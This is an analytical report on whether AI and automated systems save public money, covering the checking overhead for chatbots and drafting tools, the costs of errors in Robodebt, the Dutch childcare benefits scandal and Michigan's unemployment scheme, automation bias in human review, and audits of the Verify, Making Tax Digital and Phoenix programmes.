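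Sampling looks sensible for this type of work, and the Scottish reviewers wanted to move to it once they had more confidence in the tool. It works for counting opinions, but it can miss the single reply in which an engineer explains why a proposed rule would not work. Anyone who wants to catch such replies has to read every reply or find another way to pick them out.

The UK government expects Consult to save officials 75,000 days of manual analysis a year, worth £20 million. That appears to be all the time they now spend on such analysis, with nothing subtracted for checking. The government has also said that officials will always review the themes and how Consult sorts replies into them, so they will still need some of those days for checking.

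### Answers that nobody checks first

Nobody reads a chatbot's answer before the public does, so an agency has to test the chatbot before launch and check samples of its conversations afterwards. Canada's revenue agency launched a chatbot called Charlie in 2020 and has spent more than C$18 million on it, according to iPhone in Canada's *Auditor General Slams Ottawa's $18 Million CRA Chatbot 'Charlie'* (2025).

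When federal auditors asked Charlie, the Canada Revenue Agency's chatbot, six tax questions in 2025, it answered two correctly. Other AI tools open to the public answered five correctly, as a member of parliament pointed out in a hearing transcribed on openparliament.ca. At the time, Charlie followed fixed rules and did not write its own answers, according to CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025). Six questions are too few to measure accuracy, because a chatbot that is right half the time will get two or fewer correct about a third of the time.

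The agency's staff did no better. Auditors made 167 test calls between February and May 2025 for the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025). Agents answered general questions about individual tax correctly 17% of the time, and questions about benefits and business tax just over half the time. Accuracy made up less than 9% of an agent's performance score. Ontario's buyers gave accuracy a similarly small weight. In both cases, other people had to deal with the errors.

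A wrong answer can lead to another call. The auditors' calls lasted 50 minutes on average, including 17 with an agent. A caller with an individual tax question who could recognise wrong answers and kept ringing until she got a right one would need about six calls, taking more than an hour and a half of agents' time and five hours of her own. In 2024–25 just over 10 million calls reached an agent. If one in ten was a repeat caused by a wrong answer, and each repeat took 17 minutes, repeats would use about 290,000 hours of agents' time a year, more than the 200,000 hours claimed for Justice Transcribe.

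A chatbot reduces calls only if it prevents more than its wrong answers cause. Suppose 20 of every 100 users would otherwise have phoned, and a third of those who get a wrong answer then phone. If the chatbot is right a third of the time, as Charlie was in the small test, its 67 wrong answers lead to 22 calls, two more than without it. If it is right 90% of the time, its wrong answers lead to about three calls, and agents save nearly five hours per 100 users.

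Charlie may now be close to the better case. The agency has replaced it with a version that writes its own answers and scored about 90% in tests before release, according to *Auditor General Rebukes CRA's $18 Million 'Charlie' Chatbot for Inaccurate Answers*, a Particle News summary of press reports. If that score holds up with real taxpayers, the new version would be far more accurate than the agents the auditors called, although the questions were probably different. People who get a wrong answer and do not phone may still act on it.

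Checking a chatbot can take much less time per answer than checking case notes. A specialist who spends three minutes on each of 300 sampled answers needs 15 hours, whether the chatbot handles ten thousand conversations or ten million. But the work grows with the range of questions. The Canada Revenue Agency's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025), a briefing for its appearance before Parliament, says the new chatbot would soon draw on over 18,000 web pages, up from 6,000. If each test question concerned one page, 300 questions would cover fewer than 2% of them. The agency could choose questions in proportion to how often people ask them, but it would then hardly test rare ones.

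## What do errors cost when nobody catches them?

A wrong answer from a chatbot may waste a taxpayer's afternoon, but a claimant whom a department wrongly accuses of owing money can lose part of her wages, because the decision binds her until someone changes it. She cannot take her claim to another department. If she appeals, officials, advisers and perhaps a judge will spend far longer on her case than anyone spent deciding it. If the mistake came from a computer system, the department has probably made the same mistake in thousands of other files.

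In government, one undetected error can cancel out the time saved on many correct decisions. Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan have all paid for such errors. Their systems used fixed rules or statistics rather than generative AI, so only some of the lessons apply to today's tools.

### Australia's A$4.8bn saving

The Australian government began Robodebt in 2015 to recover overpaid benefits. Entitlement depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office supplied annual income figures, so the Department of Human Services spread the total evenly over 26 fortnights. A student who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits, appeared to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight throughout, and so to have hidden income in every fortnight of her claim. The department left it to her to prove otherwise. In a pilot, about 60% of people did not respond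 when the department tried to contact them.

The department had known that the method was unreliable. Its 2014 analysis showed that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amounts calculated manually, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). The government then raised A$1.76bn in unlawful debts against some 526,000 people, the prime minister said at a press conference (Shorten, *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*). *Accountability and justice* gives an earlier estimate of A$1.73bn and 433,000 people, about 381,000 of whom the government pursued for almost A$752m.

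| Item | A$ million |
|---|---|
| Savings in the budget, 2014–15 to 2021–22 | 4,772 |
| Savings delivered | 406 |
| Cost of running, suspending and winding up the scheme | 971 |
| Net cost | 565 |
| Public inquiry, as budgeted | 30 |
| Extra compensation approved in June 2026 | 475 |
| Legal and administration costs of that settlement | up to 73.5 |
| Net cost with the later items | about 1,144 |

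The first four figures come from the inquiry. The inquiry budget comes from APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a regulator's briefing, and the settlement figures come from Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The table leaves out debts that the government refunded or cancelled, because the government had no right to that money. It also leaves out A$112m paid under an earlier settlement, which the inquiry's figures may already include. The original package of measures promised a smaller sum, A$1.5bn over five years, according to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*.

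The savings fell short partly because officials had overestimated the number and size of the debts they would find. The online system also failed so badly that the department had to bring in many temporary staff to answer enquiries.

Many people caught the error. Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful, and a compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, took her concerns as far as the head of the department. In March 2017 a tribunal ruled that averaging was not enough evidence for a debt. The department did not appeal, but it kept using the method on everyone else until November 2019. Successful appeals corrected individual debts without changing the method.

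### Dutch parents and Michigan's unemployed

Dutch tax officials wrongly accused parents of childcare benefit fraud, or made them repay large sums over small faults in their paperwork. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how a self-learning model helped choose whom to investigate and treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Officials also read the law as requiring parents to repay a whole year's benefit for a minor fault, and the highest administrative court agreed until 2019, so a better model alone would not have prevented the scandal.

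By the end of 2025 the Dutch state had spent about €6.9bn of an €11.3bn budget on putting this right, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of written government answers to the lower house of parliament. The state had recognised 43,753 victims. Each receives at least €30,000, and the average after a full assessment is about €40,400, although some had repaid less than €2,000 a year, according to a further letter to the Tweede Kamer. These main payments make up about a quarter of the spending so far. The progress report by the Ministerie van Financiën (2026) also covers additional damages, debt relief, support from local councils, and schemes for children and former partners.

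Michigan's unemployment agency owed the federal government $3.8bn in 2010, and auditors found that it had failed to collect fraud penalties for more than three years. It commissioned an automated system to fix this (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). The system cost $52m, and the state later admitted that no human had double-checked its conclusions (Bridge Michigan, 2024).

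The agency eventually reviewed 62,784 fraud findings and overturned 43,928, or 70%. According to SBAM's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*, a business association's summary, it reversed 85% of the findings that the computer had made alone and 44% of those with an investigator involved. Michigan had made much the same mistake as Australia. Partway through the review, the State of Michigan's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reported that 72% of the reversals in cases with staff involvement concerned wages averaged over a quarter. The state refunded more than $20.8m and later agreed to a $20m settlement, which together cost nearly four-fifths as much as the system itself.

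### How many right decisions pay for a wrong one?

If a system saves $g$ on each correct decision and each wrong one costs $C$, the office needs $C/g$ correct decisions to offset one error. Suppose the system saves an hour of an official's time per decision, worth €50 with overheads. The table applies this calculation to the Dutch figures and, for comparison, to the permit office's 20-hour error.

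| What the state pays for a wrong decision | Cost | Correct decisions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Permit office: 20 hours of staff time | €1,000 | 20 |
| Average main payment to a Dutch victim | €40,400 | 808 |
| Dutch spending to the end of 2025, per victim | €157,700 | about 3,150 |
| Full Dutch budget, per victim | €258,300 | about 5,170 |

At the full Dutch cost, the system has to be right more than 99.98% of the time to break even. If it saves only six minutes a decision, as the permit office's simple drafting tool does, it needs nearly 52,000 correct decisions to offset each wrong one.

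The last two rows overstate the cost of a typical error, because some of the money goes to relatives or to handling claims from people who turn out not to be victims, and because politicians chose a generous minimum payment. But the permit office's figure of 20 hours applies only if someone corrects the mistake within weeks. Dutch parents waited years, while their debts grew and families broke up. How long an error lasts probably affects the harm it does more than how serious it was at the start.

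### A report with invented references

The Australian government has since had a smaller problem with generative AI. In 2025 its employment department published a review of the computer system it uses to penalise jobseekers. The consultancy Deloitte charged about A$440,000 for the review. Chris Rudge, a law academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the review cited academic works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from the judge in Amato, one of the court cases that ended Robodebt. Deloitte repaid the final instalment of its fee and published a corrected version, which disclosed that its staff had used a language model. The department said the recommendations still stood.

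The original report listed about 140 sources. At five minutes each, checking them all would have taken about 12 hours, a tiny part of such a contract. Evidently nobody at the consultancy or the department did it properly. An outside reader found the false references because they happened to know the field. In a less specialised report, the errors might have gone unnoticed for years.

Robodebt applied the same wrong method every time, so one good legal opinion was enough to show that the whole scheme was unlawful. A generative tool makes different mistakes from one file to the next, so an office can't tell from a single review whether the next letter will be right. It has to keep testing the tool's output, for instance by sampling.

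Other features of the scandals carry over to language models. A department that sets a savings target, puts the burden of proof on the citizen and treats silence as agreement will do similar damage whether a formula or a language model wrote the letter. Individual appeals will be an even weaker remedy if each letter contains a different error, because a ruling on one will reveal little about the others.

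### Will the reviewer notice?

The usual safeguard is to have an official approve each decision. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested a similar arrangement with students who monitored gauges in a simple flight simulator. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to mention a problem, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When it recommended a wrong action, students with the aid took that action about 65% of the time, even though gauges they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

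Officials may be more sceptical than students in a simulator, who have little at stake. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. The civil servants took part soon after the childcare benefits scandal, which may have made them more careful. The result also doesn't show how many errors they would catch, since people can trust a human expert too much.

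A software fault at a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, produced some wrong risk scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. The staff could check each score against the family's records themselves.

However, overrides do not always correct errors. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges in Virginia often gave young offenders lighter sentences than a risk tool implied. The judges presumably saw youth as a reason for mercy, even though it raised the tool's estimate of the risk of reoffending.

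Michigan's experience shows how hard review becomes when most of a computer's accusations are wrong. When the computer handled cases alone, 85 of every 100 accusations were wrong. When investigators were involved, 44% were wrong. If the investigators started with the same mix of cases and dropped only wrong accusations, they must have dropped 73 of the 85, or about six in seven, and approved the other 12 along with the 15 correct ones. This is only a rough guide, because the investigators probably received different cases.

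Critics argue that much official review is nominal, so it costs money without catching errors. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight that the policies require. He also warned that a human signature can make a faulty system look acceptable. In the permit office, a one-minute glance at each of 16,000 drafts would take 267 hours a year, or about £6,700 in pay, and would find only about a fifth of the faults, according to the search formula used earlier for checking times.

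This is a good argument against token review, but reviewers can do better if managers change the review process. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that people accepted fewer wrong suggestions with designs such as requiring them to decide before seeing the AI's answer. Participants liked these designs least. Deciding first also removes the time saving, because the reviewer does the work in full. The permit office could reserve this step for refusals, where a mistake does the most harm. If one application in ten ends in a refusal, the office would lose the saving on 1,600 cases and keep it on the other 14,400.

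Reviewers also need the power to stop a faulty system. Taylor understood what was wrong with Robodebt and told her superiors, but she could not make them act.

### What EU law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions with legal effects that a computer makes alone, though a government may allow them by law if it provides safeguards. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Having an official sign whatever the computer proposes may therefore not satisfy the rule.

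The EU's AI Act will add duties for high-risk uses, which include deciding whether people receive, lose or must repay public benefits. Suppliers will have to design these systems so that staff can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias and override the result. Authorities will have to assign the oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

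The Act does not cover software that only carries out rules written by people, so it would probably not have covered Robodebt's averaging, but it would have covered the self-learning Dutch model. The data protection rule does not make this distinction.

### Officials make mistakes too

AI tools should be compared with the officials they help or replace, who are also far from perfect, as the auditors' calls to Canadian tax agents showed. The Dutch recovery operation, which existed to correct earlier mistakes, gave parents a quick first assessment followed by a full one. The first assessment missed 14,805 people whom the second recognised as victims, about a third of all recognised victims.

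The same error rate can cause different amounts of damage. A permit caseworker who misreads a rule gets some of her 1,600 files wrong each year, and a colleague or supervisor may notice that her decisions look odd. If the office puts the same misreading into software, it will be applied consistently across all 16,000 decisions, so none will look odd beside the others.

Software errors are easier to trace afterwards than human ones. Michigan could identify tens of thousands of suspect findings because it knew which ones had involved the computer. If hundreds of officials had made the same number of mistakes over many years, the state might never have found most of them. An office that uses a generative tool keeps this advantage only if it records which drafts the tool wrote and what the reviewer changed.

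### Costs outside the department's accounts

A lawyer told Michigan Public (2015) that some Michigan claimants first heard of the accusation when the state took money from their wages or tax refunds. A case went to collection automatically if the claimant did not appeal within 30 days. Carr describes people who lost their homes or went bankrupt, and others who spent their refunds on the legal fees of getting them. The state wrongly accused about 40,000 people, but about 3,000 share the $20m settlement, an average of less than $7,000 each. Michigan Public (2022) reported that only people from whom the state had first taken money after a certain date could claim.

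Citizens also do unpaid administrative work. If each of the 526,000 Australians had spent ten hours (a guess) finding old payslips and waiting on the telephone, the total would be 5.3 million hours, or about 3,300 full-time posts for a year. None of that time would appear in the department's accounts, so a department can report a time saving when it has only moved the work to the public.

Advice bodies and courts take on some of the work that uncaught errors create. Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, had to go to court to challenge Robodebt. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommended that the federal government consider this kind of work when it next reviews legal aid funding. In the Netherlands, nearly 14,000 parents objected to the outcome of their full assessment. Judges have ordered the recovery organisation to decide a case by a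 set date 17,937 times, and it missed the date 14,083 times. Staff also had to redact and supply 13,547 case files, some more than a thousand pages long. In 2025, each file took 91 days on average.

The Australian inquiry counted the government's costs but did not try to measure the costs to society, which it called real but more subjective. It heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after the government pursued them for debts. Lawyers expect compensation payments to victims who asked for an individual assessment to start in mid-2028, more than eight years after the government stopped raising debts from averages alone.

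## What have audits found about the cost and savings of digital government programmes?

The inquiry into Robodebt found that the scheme saved A$406m, compared with the A$4.8bn promised in the budget. State auditors, who report to parliament rather than ministers, also compare promised and actual savings in programmes that never become scandals. In some of these programmes, integration costs used up much of the promised gain.

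### Testing a promised saving

Auditors compare what a department promised with what its records can support, as the National Audit Office did in *Investigation into Verify* (2019). The Government Digital Service built GOV.UK Verify so that people could prove their identity to any government service through a single online account.

The auditor starts with the business case, which a department writes to get its money approved. In 2016 the Government Digital Service estimated that Verify would cost £212m over four years and bring benefits of £873m, or about £4 for every £1 spent. The auditor then establishes the baseline, which is what the service cost before the project or would have cost without it. For Verify, this was mostly what departments would otherwise have spent on their own identity systems. The auditor next adds up the cost to date and looks for related spending in other organisations'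 accounts. Verify and its forerunner had cost £154m by September 2018, excluding what departments paid to adapt their own systems.

Finally, the auditor compares the benefits the department claims with those the evidence supports. By 2019 the Government Digital Service had cut its claim by three-quarters, to £217m, and the auditors could not reproduce even that figure. It classed the whole sum as "non-cash releasing", meaning that none of it could be taken out of budgets.

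About £148m of the £217m was the avoided cost of building another identity system for Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit. Because nobody built that system, the figure is as hard to check as an official's guess at how long a briefing would have taken without Copilot.

The table gives the same types of figures for two other programmes. The figures for Making Tax Digital, which changes how British businesses report their tax, come from the National Audit Office's *Progress with Making Tax Digital* (2023). Most of the figures for Phoenix, the Canadian government's payroll system, come from the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018). The C$5bn figure is from an official, as reported in CFJC Today's *Top public servants unanimously opposed ‘big bang’ pay switchover for public service* (2025).

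| Programme | First cost estimate | Later cost | Promised benefit | Benefit found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOV.UK Verify | £212m, 2016–20 | £154m spent, 2011–18 | £873m over four years | £217m claimed, not reproducible |
| Making Tax Digital | £226m | £1,260m | £600m a year in extra tax by 2020–21 | Probably £185m–£195m in 2019–20 |
| Phoenix | C$310m | More than C$5bn to fix its problems | C$70m a year from 2016–17 | None: it cost more than the old system |

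### Verify: a system few people could use

Verify's main problem was low take-up. The Government Digital Service forecast 25 million users by 2020, but Verify had 3.6 million by February 2019. The service also expected 46 government services to join by March 2018, but only 19 had joined a year later. Departments did not have to use Verify, and 11 of the 19 services also offered another way to log in.

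Only 48% of people who tried to sign up for Verify succeeded, against a forecast of 90%. The Department for Work and Pensions had planned for 90% of Universal Credit claimants to use Verify, but only 38% of those who tried could prove their identity with it. The department expected to spend about £40m over ten years on checking the others by hand. The agency that pays farm subsidies gave up on Verify and went back to its old registration process, with drop-in centres and a telephone helpline. This change contributed to a 40% overrun on its programme.

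Low take-up also kept the price high. The government paid private companies about £22 for each new identity check and had expected the price to fall as use grew. Departments were supposed to take over the cost, but six public bodies left £2m of invoices unpaid, some of which the Cabinet Office had sent to the wrong address.

### Making Tax Digital: the half that worked

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC) began Making Tax Digital in 2015–16 to get businesses to keep digital records and report every quarter, and to move its own records for three taxes onto a modern system. It considered doing one before the other, but did both at once because the government had already announced that everything would be ready by 2020. The estimated cost has since risen fivefold after adjusting for inflation, and HMRC now expects the extra £600m a year in tax in 2027–28, seven years late.

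When HMRC asked for more money, it also left large start-up costs for taxpayers out of its cost-benefit analysis, even though it had estimated them. A self-employed person with an income of £30,000 who kept paper records might have to spend £500 on an accountant, £200 on a computer and £253 worth of time on training and setting up software.

| £ million | May 2022 | March 2023, revised |
|---|---|---|
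| Extra tax revenue | 3,260 | 3,900 |
| HMRC's costs | 1,038 | 1,260 |
| Taxpayers' running costs, net | 895 | 102 |
| Taxpayers' start-up costs | 1,484 | 640 |
| Revenue per £1 of cost, without start-up costs | £1.69 | £2.86 |
| Revenue per £1 of cost, with start-up costs | £0.95 | £1.95 |

With the start-up costs included, the 2022 plan roughly broke even. HMRC told the auditors that including these costs would not have changed any decision. Counting only money not yet spent and benefits not yet secured, the auditors found that each further £1 would have brought in about 80p. The 2023 figures look better partly because the government no longer planned to include people earning between £10,000 and £30,000. Another £0.6bn of revenue came from new methods and assumptions, which the auditors had not checked.

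HMRC delivered the value added tax (VAT) part of the programme, introducing digital records in April 2019, as planned, for larger traders, who account for 99% of VAT. It then compared businesses that signed up early with similar ones that did not, and estimated that the change brought in £185m to £195m of extra VAT in 2019–20. The auditors accepted that the programme had probably contributed to the increase, though some of it may have had other causes. Businesses that join early may also be better organised than those that wait.

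The VAT change worked because it required little change from its users. VAT-registered businesses already reported every quarter, and the return kept the same nine boxes. Even so, the VAT part alone had cost about £295m by March 2023, more than the original estimate for all three taxes. If the extra revenue lasted, it would cover HMRC's spending in less than two years, excluding what businesses spent. The benefit came from taxpayers making fewer mistakes, which is a realised productivity gain but does not make HMRC cheaper to run.

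Income tax for the self-employed and landlords was much harder. Many had never kept digital records or reported quarterly, and HMRC had not settled how to deal with jointly owned property or with taxpayers who use several accountants. More than a thousand people joined the pilot, but HMRC had to remove most because they did not meet the conditions. Only 15 remained when the pilot stopped taking new entrants in 2022. The government had already postponed this part three times by then, and in December 2022 it postponed it again, from 2024 to 2026.

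### Phoenix: savings from a system that no longer existed

Canada's government expected its Phoenix pay system to save C$70m a year, mainly by replacing about 1,200 pay advisers' posts across its departments with 550 posts, most of them for advisers, at a single centre in New Brunswick. In 2012 IBM, the contractor, estimated that building and launching the software would cost C$274m, but the approved budget was C$155m. The executives in charge cut the project to fit the budget instead of asking for more money.

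They removed or postponed more than 100 functions, including the handling of retroactive pay. They cancelled the only pilot because critical functions had major defects and the system was unstable, and did not reschedule it because that would have delayed the launch. They did not re-examine the expected savings, which still assumed the full system. Auditors later checked 111 of the functions that pay advisers needed and found that 30 had been missing at launch. About a fifth of the others had failed a test, and nobody had retested them.

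Phoenix went live in 2016. By June 2017, 494,500 requests to change or correct pay were waiting, and many of the people who used to deal with them had gone. According to a Government of Canada document (2018), the government decided not to take the C$70m out of departments' budgets in the first three years.

The Parliamentary Budget Officer (2019) calculated that pay administration cost C$681 per account in 2009–10 under Canada's old system and C$1,073 in 2017–18 under Phoenix. Inflation explains only about a quarter of the increase. The promised saving of C$70m a year, spread over 290,000 employees, would have cut the old figure to about C$440. Spending later rose further, reaching C$937.5m in 2024–25 according to the Government of Canada's *Phoenix pay system expenditures, 2024–25*, although some of that was for ordinary pay work. The promised saving would have been worth C$700m over ten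 years.

The auditors blamed the failure on the executives' management. The department's most senior official told a parliamentary committee in 2026 that it had underestimated how hard it would be to move to a central pay office and a new system at the same time. Independent reviews traced the problems to business processes more than technology, according to Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Health Check on the Human Resources and Pay Feasibility Project* (2026). These explanations are compatible, because the government has unusually complicated pay rules and the executives cut functions that the system needed to apply them.

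### Services whose cost nobody knows

Some savings cannot be audited because there is no baseline to compare them with. From 2022 to 2025 the UK government ran a programme to bring most of its 75 most important services up to a standard it called "great", and to find out what they cost. When the programme ended, 29 of the 75 met that standard, according to a National Audit Office study reported by PublicTechnology, a news site. The auditors blamed a lack of senior support for improving departments' data.

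Audits have also found that some departments do not know what individual services cost, or how much they spend on manual workarounds for awkward systems and bad data. Such a department can count the minutes an AI tool saves on a task, but it cannot show that the service became cheaper. It may also automate the wrong step, because it does not know which step is expensive.

The EU had a similar difficulty with e-government, or online public services. The European Court of Auditors reported in 2022 that the European Commission had carried out its planned actions, but the availability of services still varied between countries. The plan contained actions only for the Commission, and member states had no obligation to follow it, according to Agence Europe's *European Court of Auditors criticises poor progress on accessibility*. The Commission could therefore complete every action without making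 a service available in any particular country.

### What integration costs consist of

Several of these programmes had the same integration costs, and most of those costs would also arise if an office connected an AI system to its case files.

Replacing an old system and keeping it both cost money. By March 2023 HMRC had moved 3.2 million VAT records to its new platform, but 14 million records for other taxes remained on the old systems, and only 1.6 million of those had a date for moving. Canada is replacing its Phoenix pay system with a commercial product called Dayforce, and knew from its own review that it should simplify its pay rules first. By September 2025 it had put one of the simplifications it identified in 2022 to the unions and had not reached agreement. It therefore ordered three extra applications so that Dayforce could handle the existing rules, at almost C$4m a year, according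 to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Modernizing the Pay System* (2026). The department now plans nine of these applications.

Bad data slows the move to a new system and causes errors afterwards. HMRC took 15 months longer than planned to transfer its VAT records because it had not foreseen the problems in them. In Canada, 29% of federal employees had an error in their basic or acting pay in 2024–25, and about two-thirds of the errors that auditors examined came from data entry. The department reports that pay was 98.4% accurate in 2025. Both figures can be right, because if 1.6% of payments are wrong and the errors fall at random over 26 paydays, about a third of employees will have at least one in a year.

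Running two systems side by side is expensive, but it can prevent worse losses. HMRC will move only one year of data for each income tax payer, so its staff will have to consult both systems for most taxpayers. Canada will run Phoenix and Dayforce together until March 2031, after shortening the overlap by three years to save money. It will start with three departments instead of switching about 350,000 people at once, which is roughly how it introduced Phoenix in 2016. The gradual start costs more at first, but any faults will affect fewer people. The auditors warn that the shorter schedule leaves less time to test the new system and to correct old errors before they pass into it.

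Training costs are harder to find in the accounts. The Canadian spending figures combine training with governance, systems changes and reporting in a single line of C$17.3m. The estimate of more than C$4.2bn for Dayforce excludes departments' own transition spending, which would include staff training. For Making Tax Digital, taxpayers trained themselves at their own expense.

Manual work can continue for years after a digital system is introduced. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts* (2026), a briefing for the committee, includes monthly figures for the centre that handles pay for 49 departments and agencies. In the month to 25 March 2026, ten years after the Phoenix pay system went live, staff processed 79,000 of 104,000 transactions by hand. The share handled by software fell from 28% in the month to April 2025 to 24% in the latest month, although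 the department had been adding automation and AI tools. This was possibly in part because staff were working through older and more difficult cases.

The department also left verification overhead out of its processing times. It counted only the time that pay advisers spent on a transaction, not the time spent verifying their work or waiting for other departments to send or correct documents. A tool that halved the advisers' time would therefore halve the reported processing time, even if employees waited just as long. The auditors also found that the department had no plan to measure whether Dayforce would make pay cheaper to process. The department has since agreed to measure this.

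### Does AI face the same conditions?

In 2024 AI was mostly at an early stage in the British government. Of the 89 public bodies the National Audit Office surveyed, 87 replied. Of those, 37% had deployed AI, typically for one or two purposes, while 70% were piloting or planning it, typically for four. There were roughly five planned or trial uses for every one in operation. The auditors warned that large gains would depend on replacing ageing systems, improving data and changing how offices work. Use has grown since, so the survey now mainly shows where government started.

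Twelve European audit institutions, including those of France and Albania, jointly examined their governments' readiness for AI between May 2024 and December 2025. Their report is the *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026) from EUROSAI, the association of Europe's state auditors. The report's percentages are less precise than they look because they are based on at most twelve answers, and on ten or fewer for the questions about AI projects.

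Seven of nine countries reported productivity gains from AI, but five of nine had no mechanism for evaluating what AI projects achieved. If the same nine answered both questions, at least three reported gains that they had no regular way of measuring. Of the six countries that named their indicators, five measured productivity, workload or use of resources, and only two measured the accuracy of the AI system. Half the countries that described their gains mentioned lower costs, but the report gives figures for only one, which reported savings of €20.4m in 2022 and expected them to reach €60m in 2024.

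These answers show that governments think AI is helping them, and they may well be right, but the answers are weak evidence of how much it helps. In most of these countries, an auditor who followed the Verify procedure could identify the claimed benefits but would find little to test them against.

AI projects face obstacles already seen in the older programmes. According to the National Audit Office of Lithuania's *International audit* (2026), a summary of the same audit, 92% of countries named a shortage of specialists as the main obstacle, and 63% reported technical incompatibility between systems. Where data are poor, AI projects often stay at the pilot stage. Lithuania's auditor general warned that without trained specialists an AI assistant would become "an additional administrative burden".

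Auditors in New South Wales, Australia, reached similar findings in 2026 when they examined ten agencies that use AI more than most. According to IDM's *NSW Agencies Cannot Say What AI They Run*, a trade-press account, fragmented old systems made integration difficult, and most of the agencies did not track their AI spending centrally. An agency that does not know what it spends on AI cannot calculate its net savings. Suppliers are also moving from a fixed price per user to charges based on the amount of text a model processes, so a cost that used to be predictable now rises with use.

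One of the state's systems does have checking built in. It examines roadside photographs for drivers without seatbelts and discards most images before anyone sees them. At least three people review each suspected offence before a driver receives a fine. The verification overhead therefore grows with the number of suspected offences, not the number of cars.

A payroll program such as Phoenix stops when a form is incomplete, whereas a language model can often work out what the form means. This may reduce the cost of cleaning data, but someone then has to check the model's reading, so verification overhead offsets part of the saving. An agent that uses the same screens as a caseworker might also avoid the expense of connecting two systems, but it would still read the same out-of-date records.

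The department that runs Canada's pay centre says that AI will play a key role in processing transactions. But about 70% of overpayments arise because someone enters or processes a change late, and many of those delays happen in other departments before the case reaches the centre, so faster processing at the centre cannot remove them.

### Assistants without a programme

Supporters of AI can reply that these are the wrong comparisons. The British government gave Copilot to 20,000 civil servants without moving any tax records. The two offices in Brasília used free chatbots that were not connected to their case systems, and their main expense was a short course. Verify needed millions of users to bring its price down, but an assistant can pay for itself with a single user, because the employer buys licences individually and can cancel those that nobody uses. The Australian Treasury calculated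 that 13 minutes a week of better-used time covers the price.

This argument is strong on risk, since an office that tries ten licences for a year cannot lose billions, but weaker on the size of the gain. An assistant outside the case system can draft a letter, but a caseworker still has to find the facts, paste them in, check the result and enter the decision. The same kind of manual work survived beside Phoenix. Individual adoption also creates problems that no business case records. The New South Wales agencies listed staff use of unauthorised AI tools among their difficulties, and an office cannot sample a tool's errors if it does not know its staff are using it.

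The permit office's simple drafting tool is worth about £10,500 a year after deducting the cost of checking time and licences. The tool that prepares the whole decision saves 19 minutes a case, or about 5,070 hours worth £127,000. The office must connect this second tool to its records so that it can read the application, the medical evidence and earlier decisions.

The larger tool would save about £116,000 more a year, before its running costs. If integration cost £300,000, the extra saving would repay it in just over two and a half years, provided the office made good use of the hours. If the cost rose fivefold, as HMRC's did, repayment would take nearly 13 years, and the office would probably have replaced the tool and paid to integrate another long before then.

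## Does the time saved reach public budgets?

The permit office's larger tool saves about 5,070 hours a year, the equivalent of a little over three of its ten posts. If three caseworkers leave and the manager does not replace them, the pay cost of a decision falls from £25 to £17.50. If all ten stay and have a backlog to clear, they can decide about 23,400 applications a year at £17.08 each.

The National Audit Office's *Government workforce planning* (2026) sets out much the same choices and adds another, spending more time with each client. It also lists obstacles, including employment contracts, concern for staff wellbeing and how people choose to use the time they save.

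### Minutes that combine

Auditors are sceptical that small savings add up. The National Audit Office's *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (May 2026) advised audit committees that the large financial savings promised had not yet materialised in government or in companies. Speeding up one step does little for the whole process when the work then waits for approval, and a few minutes saved on each of many tasks rarely add up to a useful block of time.

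The warning applies more to some jobs than others. A caseworker starts the next file as soon as she finishes the last, so any time she saves on one goes to the next. A policy official who saves eight minutes before a meeting and eleven after lunch cannot use either to take work from a colleague.

Whether saved time frees a post also depends on team size. The Department for Work and Pensions estimated that Copilot saved its users 19 minutes a day, about 4% of a 7.4-hour day. At that rate, a team of ten saves less than half a post's worth of time. Freeing one post takes more than 23 people, and their work must be similar enough for the others to take over the leaver's share.

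Offices may also receive more work, because the public can use AI too. According to the audit office's guide, AI makes it easier to apply for things and to send in poor or repeated submissions. The permit office's simple drafting tool saves two minutes per decision after checking, so a 3.4% rise in applications would use up the saving. The larger tool could absorb a rise of up to 46%.

### What a decision cost before the tool

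An office can show that the cost of a decision fell from £25 to £17.50 only if it knows the earlier figure. Some departments lack such a baseline, partly because they do not ask staff to record how they spend their time, according to the National Audit Office's *Improving government's productivity through better cost information* (2025). Officials typically divide total costs between services using broad assumptions.

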